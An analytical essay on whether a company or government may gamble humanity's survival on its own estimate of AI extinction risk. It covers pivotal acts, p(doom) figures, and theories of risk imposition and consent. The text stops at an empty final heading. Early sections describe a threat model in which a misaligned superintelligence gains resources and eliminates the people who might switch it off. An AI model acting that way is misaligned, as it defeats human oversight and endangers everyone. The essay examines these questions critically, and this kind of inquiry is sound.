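# The moral legitimacy of gambling humanity's survival on a private estimate of AI risk

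## Who might take the gamble, and why a high risk estimate tempts them

Some AI researchers believe that AI systems far more capable than people will probably kill everyone, possibly soon after somebody builds them. If they are right, an action with a large chance of killing everyone could still give humanity better odds of survival than waiting. The moral question is whether a person, a company or a government may take such an action based on its own estimate of the danger, when billions of people would bear the risk without agreeing to it.

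### What people fear, and the number they put on it

The bleakest well-known account of AI risk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) starts from artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best human scientists. Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can multiply an AI's computing power by connecting more chips, and an AI that is good at AI research can help improve itself. The researchers expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, and they expect those goals to be the wrong ones because the field knows far too little about alignment, the work of giving an AI the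 goals its makers intend.

A misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, and people both use resources and might switch it off. Yudkowsky adds that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first real failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

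People in the field often sum up their view of the risk in a single number, their "probability of doom" or p(doom), which is the probability they assign to AI wiping out humanity or doing something about as bad. The term has spread beyond the field. MIRI's chief executive recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 US Senate forum on AI by asking everyone there for their p(doom). Answers vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that 10% over the next twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) gives their median answer as 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question, and their average as between 15% and 20%.

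These figures are hard to compare. Hinton's 10% covers twenty years, while his "more than 50%" has no end date. The survey also counted outcomes similarly bad to extinction. MIRI's claim is about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, and it leaves open how likely that is. The moral question requires two more exact quantities. The **default risk** is the probability of human extinction if nobody takes the gamble. The **gamble risk** is the probability of human extinction if somebody does. The default risk therefore averages over everything that might happen without the gamble: a treaty, a lucky technical breakthrough, a reckless competitor, or superintelligence turning out to be much further off than people feared.

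### The pivotal act

The action people usually have in mind is a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a site that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It contrasts them with existential catastrophes, which make a large negative difference on the same timescale. The entry calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should resist stretching it, because anybody with a favourite project will be tempted to argue that the project somehow helps to save the world.

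So the bar is very high. Curing cancer does not clear it, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. The entry explains why with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome, but the game is still the same game. The candidates on Arbital's list include an AI of limited scope that could copy human researchers into software and run them at great speed, or one that could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising. (Human intelligence enhancement is on the list too, if it is strong enough. A unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.)

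Yudkowsky's best-known example is cruder. It is to use an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. He has said that he does not actually advocate this. He picked it as a mild overestimate of the power an actor would need to stop everybody else from destroying the world a few months later. He thinks the act requires a dangerous AI because nothing weaker would suffice. If safe tools were enough to stop every other developer, people could use them today. On his view, an AI strong enough to do it is also strong enough to kill everyone if its makers have got something wrong, so using it is a gamble.

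People now often use "pivotal act" more loosely, for any action that would significantly delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous AI, according to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an entry in an online collection of AI safety questions. A human attack on a single AI laboratory might count in this looser sense but not in Yudkowsky's, because he meant an act that uses powerful AI and resolves the danger from AI. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) objects to this drift, especially to people applying the term to anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting solution, or if it can continue for as long as necessary.

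For the ethics, the useful definition lies between these: a pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually one that uses very powerful AI, whose purpose is to stop anyone else from building AI that destroys humanity. Arbital's definition covers only acts that have good results, so by that definition a pivotal act cannot fail. But an actor can choose only to attempt such an act, and the attempt may kill everybody.

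Few actors could take such a gamble. The obvious candidate is a company at the front of AI development, or a small group inside it that controls its strongest system. A government could do it through a company on its territory or its own programme. Under the looser usage, many more actors could, since sabotage does not require a superintelligence.

### Why a high estimate makes a bad gamble look good

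The argument for going ahead is short:

1. If the actor holds back, humanity goes extinct with probability *d*, the default risk.
2. If the actor takes the gamble, humanity goes extinct with probability *g*, the gamble risk.
3. Extinction is so much worse than anything else at stake that the actor should choose whichever option makes it less likely.
4. So the actor should take the gamble whenever *g* is lower than *d*.

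This argument requires only that *g*, the risk of the gamble, be smaller than *d*, the risk without it. The higher someone's estimate of *d*, the riskier the gambles the argument allows. Somebody who puts *d* at 5% will accept only gambles with a risk below 5%, while somebody who puts it at 99% has reason, on this argument, to accept a plan with a 98% chance of killing everyone.

Take a plan with a gamble risk of 50%. Its effect depends entirely on the default risk that one sets it against:

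| Default risk | Effect of the plan on extinction risk | Chance of survival without the plan | Chance of survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | up 45 points | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | up 30 points | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | none | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | down 40 points | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | down 49 points | 1% | 50% |

Two people can thus agree on every technical detail of the plan and still disagree about whether it is a rescue or an atrocity. If we read the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues as a default risk, then by that estimate the plan would make extinction five to ten times more likely. Hinton's two remarks lead to opposite conclusions, because the plan is a disaster if the default risk is 10% and an improvement if it is anything above 50%.

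Suppose a company has built an AI that it believes could disable every rival project in the world. It puts the default risk at 90%, because it expects another developer to build a misaligned superintelligence within a few years. It puts the gamble risk at 50%. Both figures are private estimates that nobody outside the company has checked or accepted, and nobody outside has agreed to the deployment. By the company's own figures, going ahead raises humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 50%. With roughly eight billion people alive, that means 4 billion expected deaths instead of 7.2 billion, not counting future generations.

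The 50% combines the risk that the attempt kills everyone with the risk that it fails and leaves the original danger in place. Suppose the company thinks there is a 45% chance that its system kills everyone. If that does not happen, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan fails and the original 90% risk remains, and otherwise the danger is gone for good. The total risk is then 0.45 + (0.55 × 0.1 × 0.9), or almost exactly 50%. In this version, the company itself creates most of the gamble risk and expects others to create most of the default risk, but both count equally in the calculation.

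### What Yudkowsky said he would accept

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, and one passage sounds very much like the company's reasoning. He wrote that if somebody could get a powerful AI to carry out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, he would take it.

Yudkowsky makes this remark to show how little success he would settle for, given that he expected none. He is explaining what he means when he calls alignment lethally difficult, and he wants to head off the reply that he is demanding perfection. He is not asking for provable safety or for an AI that shares human values exactly, and would accept any method that gave a significant chance of there being survivors. By itself the remark reads like an offer to toss a coin over a billion lives, but he doubts that this choice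 would ever come up in practice. He thinks that if developers got as far as an AI that was less than roughly certain to kill everybody, only slightly more effort would probably bring the chance below 5%.

His threshold is a billion deaths, not extinction, so a system that just met it might have a gamble risk well below 50%. He is also describing an outcome he would be glad to get. The passage does not discuss who would have the right to go ahead, or what the other eight billion people might think. Still, by saying "I'll take it" he accepts the trade, which makes sense only if the default risk is very high. In late 2021 he had called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

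He and his colleagues have since put their effort elsewhere. Until 2023 MIRI put much more hope in an alignment advance than in an international agreement to stop the spread of dangerous AI. It then changed course because its researchers had lost hope that technical solutions would arrive in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the warnings more seriously than the researchers had expected. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

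Yudkowsky and Soares now ask for a global ban. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, would bar member states from developing superintelligence by any means or permitting work that materially advances toward it. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors would be monitored, and a new international agency would verify compliance. They advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of hand. On a companion page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that signatory states may have to use military force against a country that insists on continuing.

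Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and that two members of the US Congress announced their own legislation. Such a ban would stop both the company in the running case and its rivals, since all of them would need the forbidden system.

### One deployment or a long series of steps

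The running case has a clear moment of decision, when someone orders the company's system deployed. Almost nothing in present AI development looks like that. Companies train one model, test it, release it and start on a stronger one, and no one announces at any step that humanity's survival is at stake. The risk can still build up. If each of ten successive generations of models carried an independent 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%.

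Companies in this position can reason much as the company with the pivotal act does. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) reports the account of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He described a race in which even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down, because competitors could forge ahead. In terms of *d* and *g*, each company thinks that superintelligence is coming anyway and that the odds are better if it gets there first. But the default risk in this setting is partly the companies' own work, since each company's estimate counts the others as reckless competitors.

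A low estimate can also tempt people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a national leader who believes that superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think this belief is badly mistaken but concede that some state might be reckless enough to act on it. That leader would be gambling for gain, whereas the company with the pivotal act claims to be reducing everyone's risk, including its own.

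People also disagree about which of the two settings matters more for survival. In the comments on the 2022 post about the meaning of "pivotal act", one participant compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence and only rarely with one heroic intervention, and argued that most AI safety will come the same way. Another answered that AI destroys the world by default, and that reaching a good future will take some major deliberate event rather than a smooth process. If the first participant is right, we should judge AI companies by their daily conduct, but if the second is right, somebody will eventually face the company's choice.

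### Justified, legitimate, excused

Suppose the company goes ahead. There are three separate questions to ask about what it did, and people often run them together.

One question is whether the act is justified, that is, whether the balance of moral reasons supports it. Answering it means comparing *g* with *d* and weighing whatever else counts for or against the act, such as the rights of the people the company endangers.

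A separate question is whether the act is legitimate, which depends on whether the company has the right to make this decision for the people it affects. Being correct does not by itself give it that right. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult who has refused may save the patient's life and be correct about every medical fact, but the decision belonged to the patient. A legitimate decision can also be a bad one, as when a parliament follows proper procedure in voting for a dam that it should never have built.

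The last question is whether the company's staff can be excused from blame. Suppose the true default risk was 10% and the company's estimate of 90% was an honest mistake. Then, by the true odds, the deployment made extinction five times more likely. The staff might still deserve little blame, just as a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug deserves little if the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. How much they deserve would depend on how they arrived at the figure and whether they ignored people who told them it was wrong. But the excuse would not make the deployment right or give anyone else a reason to allow it, and a colleague who noticed the nurse's mistake in time should likewise stop the injection.

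## When exposing people to a risk wrongs them

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and the bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes you would decline.

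He thinks the head of an AI company who releases a very capable model has a stronger duty to hold back than the driver does. The passengers know the odds at the bridge, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model turns on humanity. The model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asks the passengers before taking the risk, and the head of the company does not ask the people the release endangers.

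Suppose he had not asked, and the car had landed safely. The passengers would be unhurt but would still have good reason to be furious. Philosophers call what the driver did a **risk imposition**, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. Explaining why it was wrong is harder, because he also imposes a small risk on his passengers, and on every pedestrian he passes, whenever he drives normally. A good account has to explain why the jump was wrong and normal driving is not.

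### Adding up the expected deaths

On the simplest account, we multiply each harm by its probability and weigh the total against the benefits. Jumping the bridge saves five minutes but causes 0.04 expected deaths (a 1% risk of death for each of four people), a harm that far outweighs the benefit. Normal driving easily passes the same test.

Even a tiny risk to all of humanity looks serious when measured in expected deaths. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The toll grows if we count people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth, and a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all comes to 10 billion expected deaths.

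Häggström does not fully trust these sums, because they multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. Some of Bostrom's higher estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, would make it reckless to cross a street, since crossing has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. He thinks 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he will not call the release forbidden on that basis alone.

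It is also questionable whether expected deaths should settle the matter. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the usual argument for minimising them relies on large numbers. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people a year will die without them, because random variation averages out over thousands of accidents. This reasoning does not apply to an event that happens once. Hansson's example is nuclear war, and extinction fits at least as well.

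This matters for the company introduced earlier, which puts the risk at 90% by default and 50% if it takes the gamble. By its figures the gamble saves 3.2 billion lives in expectation, but in any actual outcome either everyone survives or nobody does. Still, Hansson's point removes only one argument for the gamble. A person who wants to live can prefer a 50% chance of survival to a 10% chance even if the gamble is taken only once.

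Hansson's other objection is about who bears the risk. A chemical factory has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman means fewer expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights. This objection seems not to apply to an extinction gamble, since everyone runs the same risk. Rights theorists start from another fact that a count of expected deaths ignores, which is that some people choose the gamble and everyone else merely undergoes it.

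### A right that others not put you at risk

If you have a right that nobody kill you, you might also have a right that nobody risk killing you. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of harm has to be before imposing the risk stops violating your rights. If no probability is small enough, the right forbids almost everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) gives the example of driving a car in a town where somebody else lives, which slightly raises that person's risk of death.

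In "Imposing Risks", Judith Thomson imagines turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, killing her neighbour. She says that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. Critics have replied that both cannot be true, because turning on the stove was what caused the death. If the critics are right, either she wronged nobody by causing the death, or we all do wrong whenever a harmless-looking act turns out badly.

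One way to avoid prohibiting every risk is to say that only risks above some probability violate rights. Nozick doubted that a rights theorist could defend such a threshold. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain can violate rights however small it is, it is unclear why a risk should need a minimum probability to do so. Hansson adds that nothing in a theory of rights determines where the threshold should be. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* similarly concludes that the problem looks fatal for a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

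The exact location of the threshold matters less here than these writers suggest. A right that allowed people to impose a 1% chance of death on others for the sake of five minutes would offer almost no protection. The company's gamble carries a 45% chance that its own system kills everyone, and no plausible threshold is that high. Uncertainty about the threshold is a real difficulty when judging a release with a one-in-ten-million risk.

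McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to risks, even tiny ones, but denies that rights are absolute. He borrows an example from Thomson in which a man suddenly needs a little of a drug to save his life, and the neighbour who owns plenty of it is away on holiday. The man may take some, but doing so infringes her right, which is why he owes her compensation afterwards. Whether an infringement is permissible depends on how much good it does and how much it burdens the person whose right it is. If the neighbour had needed the drug to save her own life, he would not have been permitted to take it.

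McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad for you beforehand as a certain one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify it. The pleasure of a country drive is enough to justify a very small risk to people along the road, and getting a badly injured passenger to hospital may justify speeding. He thinks no amount of good would normally justify the most serious risks, such as exposing somebody to high levels of radiation, except in self-defence "and the like".

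One pair of cases does not fit the scale. A man goes for a drive every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. If he instead got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, with one bullet in a million-chamber gun, the risk and benefit would be the same, yet many people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suspects that they care about what the man intends, and says a rights theorist can add intentions to the scale. On that test AI developers are like the driver, because nobody's death is part of their plan. Their innocent purpose makes the risk easier to justify, but the risk may still be large.

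His account also depends on compensation, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes limiting the risks people may impose according to whether the harm could be repaired. One version of the principle holds that it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but too large for anyone to realistically repair. For example, a company should not risk a dam failure that would flood a valley if it could not repair the damage. By that standard, an extinction risk is about as bad as a risk can be, though the principle needs some exception for cases in which every option, including waiting, risks a harm beyond repair.

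### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the same right as McCarthy but asks a different question about when it gives way. He wants a rule that he could defend to each exposed person, and he reaches it by repairing one rule after another:

1. A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets a factory poison its neighbours as long as customers elsewhere gain enough.
2. The greater benefit must go to the person at risk. This is too strict, because a stranger's driving endangers you and brings you nothing.
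3. Alternatively, the risk may belong to a shared practice that benefits you overall. You may drive and so may the stranger. But this permits only swaps of like for like.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. You put up with the factory near your home, and people near another factory put up with the one that makes things you use.
5. The system must also be equitable.

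The last revision addresses a case in which a protected upper class benefits greatly from everybody's risk-taking, while workers in dangerous jobs end up only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Rule 4 permits that arrangement, but Hansson thinks the workers can also demand a fair share of the advantages.

This explains the taxi case well. Nearly everybody both gains from ordinary traffic and imposes risk by taking part in it. Bridge-jumping is not part of that practice, and passengers would be worse off in a society where taxi drivers did it.

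AI development does much worse by Hansson's rule. An engineer with shares in the company and a farmer in Malawi would both die if a model killed everyone, but if all goes well, the engineer becomes rich and the farmer may get a better crop forecast. The farmer cannot impose a comparable risk in return. A defender of the companies could reply that a really successful AI would cure diseases and end poverty everywhere, which would benefit the farmer enormously. But the rule would require an actual arrangement to deliver the farmer's share.

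### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also forbids offsetting one person's loss with the combined gains of others. On his view, an act is right if we can justify it to everyone by principles nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on them, so we compare complaints one at a time and never add them together. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of people a mild headache, we must save Ann, because no single headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers.

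Risk makes this harder because we have to decide which complaints to compare. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there are three candidate vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
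| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | A 0.1% chance of death | A death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whom doctors can already name, die, and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | A death |

**Ex ante** contractualists judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand. They choose the second vaccine, because a 0.1% chance of death gives a child a weaker complaint than a paralysed leg does. **Ex post** contractualists judge by what actually happens to people. They choose the first vaccine, because some of the million children will almost certainly die under the second, and death gives a child a stronger complaint than paralysis does.

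Frick defends the ex ante view by considering each child separately. If full health scores 10, death scores 0, and life with one paralysed leg scores 8 for Ann, the second vaccine gives her an expected score of 9.99, so somebody who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens later, we can tell each child that our choice was the best one for her when we made it. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

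Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it, mainly because of the following case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass, and the other 25 are extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill Zeta, or at the others, which will disfigure the 25 hostages inside with flying glass and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists spare Zeta. In a second version, the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist must tell him to kill the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see how making the boxes opaque could make that right, and it is hard to disagree with him.

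The other worry is that contractualists cannot deal with everyday risk at all. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct. Scanlon and James Lenman both favour some version of the reply that we may impose risks if we take reasonable precautions, but somebody has to decide how many precautions are reasonable. An airline could always make one more inspection, and the natural way to decide when to stop is to compare the cost of another inspection with the number of lives it would save, which again means adding up harms. Ex ante contractualists avoid the charge in simple cases because they discount each complaint by its probability, but Rüger argues that they too end up adding harms across people without admitting it.

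### When everyone lives or dies together

Frick's second vaccine works or fails independently for each child, so about 1,000 deaths are nearly certain. Suppose instead that all the doses come from one batch, which has a 99.9% chance of working for everyone and a 0.1% chance of working for nobody. Each child's risk and the expected number of deaths, 1,000, stay the same, but now probably no child will die, and there is a small chance that all one million will.

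For an ex ante contractualist, the vaccine is still the best choice. The case is harder for an ex post contractualist, who rejected the original vaccine because some child would die, since now probably no child will. If we count only the harms we expect to happen, the shared gamble looks better than the one that kills a few children for certain. But counting every possible harm at full strength, however improbable, would rule out even ordinary acts like turning on a stove.

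Extinction is a single-batch case, in which everyone has the same fate. That helps the ex ante view, because Rüger's villain depended on a hidden victim whom we sacrifice so that others can avoid a smaller harm, and here there is no such victim. Humanity's situation is close to that of a single patient who faces a dangerous operation. Frick's argument probably works better here than in any other setting.

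Ex ante contractualism also produces a very strange result. Suppose we can save one named person from certain death by doing something that carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each of the 8 billion others has a complaint about a millionth as strong as that of the person we would leave to die. Since an ex ante contractualist never adds complaints together, she should save the one. If she did the same for a million people in turn, the chance that humanity would go extinct along the way would be about 63%.

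Tomi Francis works on partial aggregation, a middle position on which many serious harms can together outweigh a somewhat more serious one, but trivial harms never can. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people, even if it means failing to prevent the same harm to a few people who are certain to suffer it. He also objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to people we can identify. If he is right, a contractualist must at some point consider how many people are harmed, so the 8,000 expected deaths matter.

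Extinction would also be bad in a way that isn't part of any individual's complaint. A 2% extinction risk and a policy that is certain to kill a random 2% of humanity give each living person the same chance of dying. But after the policy, about 7.84 billion people would remain to mourn, rebuild and have children. Many people think the extinction risk is worse because it also endangers everything that later generations would have done. Scanlon's contractualism excludes such impersonal reasons, so anyone who shares this view needs another moral theory to explain it.

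### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. At the time, he was working at OpenAI on making its products safer.

Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. When asked for that estimate, he also said about 2%, this time for the chance that the generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in *saving* humanity, so he favoured continuing with extreme caution. Häggström reads the parameter in light of that argument, as the level of risk below which the danger is not a good reason to halt AI development.

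On either reading, 2 per cent is a lot of risk. It is twice the risk the taxi driver offered, and with 8 billion people it means 160 million expected deaths. The name is also slightly misleading, because Faust staked his own soul, while Aaronson's number applies to everyone, including people who would not give up their lives for an answer to any question.

Häggström warns against using such a number to approve individual models. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it seems acceptable for the next one, and for every competitor's releases too. If each release has an independent probability *p* of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, humanity's chance of survival falls below half at the 35th release, to 49.3%, even though somebody judged each release acceptable.

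| Risk accepted for each release | Releases until extinction is more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 |

The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the risks of each release are independent. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether models built by present methods could ever turn on people, the first few releases would partly settle that doubt, and the total risk might level off well below 50%. But each generation is more capable than the last, so surviving ten weak models may show little about the eleventh. In either case, approving releases one at a time against a fixed number is inadequate, because a company could pass that test every time without anybody considering the total risk.

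Accumulated risk is also a problem for the threshold view of rights. If you have a right against a 5% chance of death but none against a 2% chance, then three companies can each impose a 2% chance on you without violating your rights, even though together they impose nearly 6%. A sensible threshold has to apply to the total risk that an industry imposes on you over some period.

### What regulators allow

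Safety regulators do roughly that, because they usually set their limits per person per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year as about the most that an industry may impose on members of the public. It regards risks below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and expects companies to reduce risks between those levels as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the stricter goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of prompt accidental death, an increase of about 5 in 10 million a year.

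These limits are annual, so a 10% risk can be compared with them only if it covers a stated period. Hinton's 10% estimate, which MIRI quotes, covers twenty years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.53% a year, or 1 in 190. This annual risk is more than fifty times the British upper limit and more than five thousand times the level the British regulator considers broadly acceptable. Twenty years at the upper limit would add up to a risk of only 0.2%.

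Those limits cover the risk to each individual, not the number of people who could die together. The British regulator has a separate guideline that an accident killing fifty or more people should be no more likely than about 1 in 5,000 a year. Hinton's figure is about 26 times that, for an event that would kill 160 million times as many people as the guideline's fifty.

Regulators limit the danger a factory adds for people who would otherwise be fairly safe, so their numbers fit a company that builds powerful AI for profit but fit a rescue poorly. Doctors give cancer patients drugs that would never be allowed in drinking water. Some patients die of the treatment, but the disease would kill many more. The company in the running case claims to be in the doctor's position. If its 90% estimate is right, none of its options comes anywhere near a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the only useful comparison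 is between the dangers of those options.

### A gamble that lowers everyone's risk

If the company's figures are correct, which is a very generous assumption, someone who only adds up expected deaths will tell it to go ahead unless a better option exists. An ex ante contractualist has nearly as strong a reason to agree, since the company could tell each person, as Frick tells each child, that the choice was in her own best interest. But Frick's argument rests on a demanding principle, which requires an option to be better than every alternative and better for every person.

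The company has compared the gamble only with doing nothing. Suppose that six more months of testing would reduce the gamble's risk from 50% to 40%, and that there is a 2% chance of a rival's AI killing everyone in the meantime. Waiting and then gambling has a total risk of 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.40), or about 41%, so acting today is unjustifiable even though it is better than never acting. Acting today would also be unjustifiable if a treaty, a warning to governments or a smaller intervention would do better. The comparison must also include any later gambles. If each gamble gives humanity only ten years before the company must take another 50% gamble, humanity's chance of surviving four rounds is about 6%, which is worse than the 10% it started with.

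The condition about every person is harder to meet than it looks, because lowering everybody's extinction risk does not improve everybody's prospects. If the default catastrophe is five years away, a woman of 88 who can expect four more years will probably never see it. The gamble has a 45% chance of killing her this week, so she loses about 1.8 expected years. Tens of millions of people die every year from other causes, so hundreds of millions are in something like her position. A ten-year-old with 65 years ahead of her gains about 22 expected years from the same gamble. An ex ante contractualist who compares the strongest complaints would still side with the child, but the company could not honestly claim to have done what was best for the old woman.

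Hansson's rule adds a condition about where the danger came from. He would reject a system that leaves workers only slightly better off than they would be with no society at all, and people could object similarly to a rescue by an AI company. If the company helped start the race that produced the 90% risk, it is like an arsonist who offers the tenants a 50% chance on the fire escape. They may be wise to take it, but the arrangement is still unfair, and their improved odds do not show that he was entitled to set those odds. A government that had opposed the race from the start would have a much better case for the same gamble, provided it also accepted that others in its position could do the same.

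For a rights theorist, whether the company wrongs people depends on how she counts the risk it imposes. If she subtracts the danger the company removes from the danger it creates, most people are better off, and she has little to object to. If she counts only the danger it creates, the company imposes a 45% chance of death on each person, which McCarthy's scale would normally rule out whatever the benefits. The case of the surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient favours the second way of counting. The operation wrongs the patient even if it improves her odds, because the surgeon is the one who cuts her. The company would be doing something similar to eight billion people, so it would need either their agreement or an emergency in which it could rightly act without it.

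## Actual, presumed and hypothetical consent

If everyone in Häggström's taxi had agreed to the jump, the driver would have taken the same risk without wronging them, because each passenger would have given up a claim against him that normally only that passenger could give up.

The company in the running case has not asked anyone for consent, but its defenders could say that people presumably agree, as doctors presume that an unconscious patient agrees to treatment. Or they could appeal to **hypothetical consent**, the agreement people supposedly would give if asked under stated conditions.

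### What makes consent valid

Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. During the twentieth century, informed consent replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to cruel Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research on human subjects.

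On the usual account, consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, chooses freely and knows enough about what she is agreeing to. She may not need to know much. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that she must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be consenting to. A patient need not understand how a drug works. By the same standard, people could consent to the deployment of an AI system without knowing how it works, but they would have to know that it might kill them and everyone else.

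Hansson thinks informed consent may work between a company and its individual customers or employees, but that does not help an AI company much. Someone who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's terms of service does not know that she might be agreeing to a risk of human extinction, so she has not agreed to one. The farmer in Malawi may never have accepted any terms at all.

A right to consent includes a right to refuse. A competent Jehovah's Witness may turn down a blood transfusion that would save his life, even if every doctor thinks he is making a terrible mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this veto with Plato's view that citizens should submit to able rulers as the sick submit to physicians. A democrat can answer Plato by arguing that large groups often judge well, but that argument doesn't justify the patient's veto, because a patient is one person and usually not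 an expert.

A better defence of the patient's veto starts from the distinction between estimating a risk and evaluating it, drawn in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006). Experts can often estimate the chance that an operation will kill you. Whether the operation is worth that chance is a moral question, and in medicine the patient alone has the authority to answer it. So even if the company's figures of 90% and 50% were exactly right, it could not infer from them whether people wanted to take the gamble.

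### A veto for eight billion people

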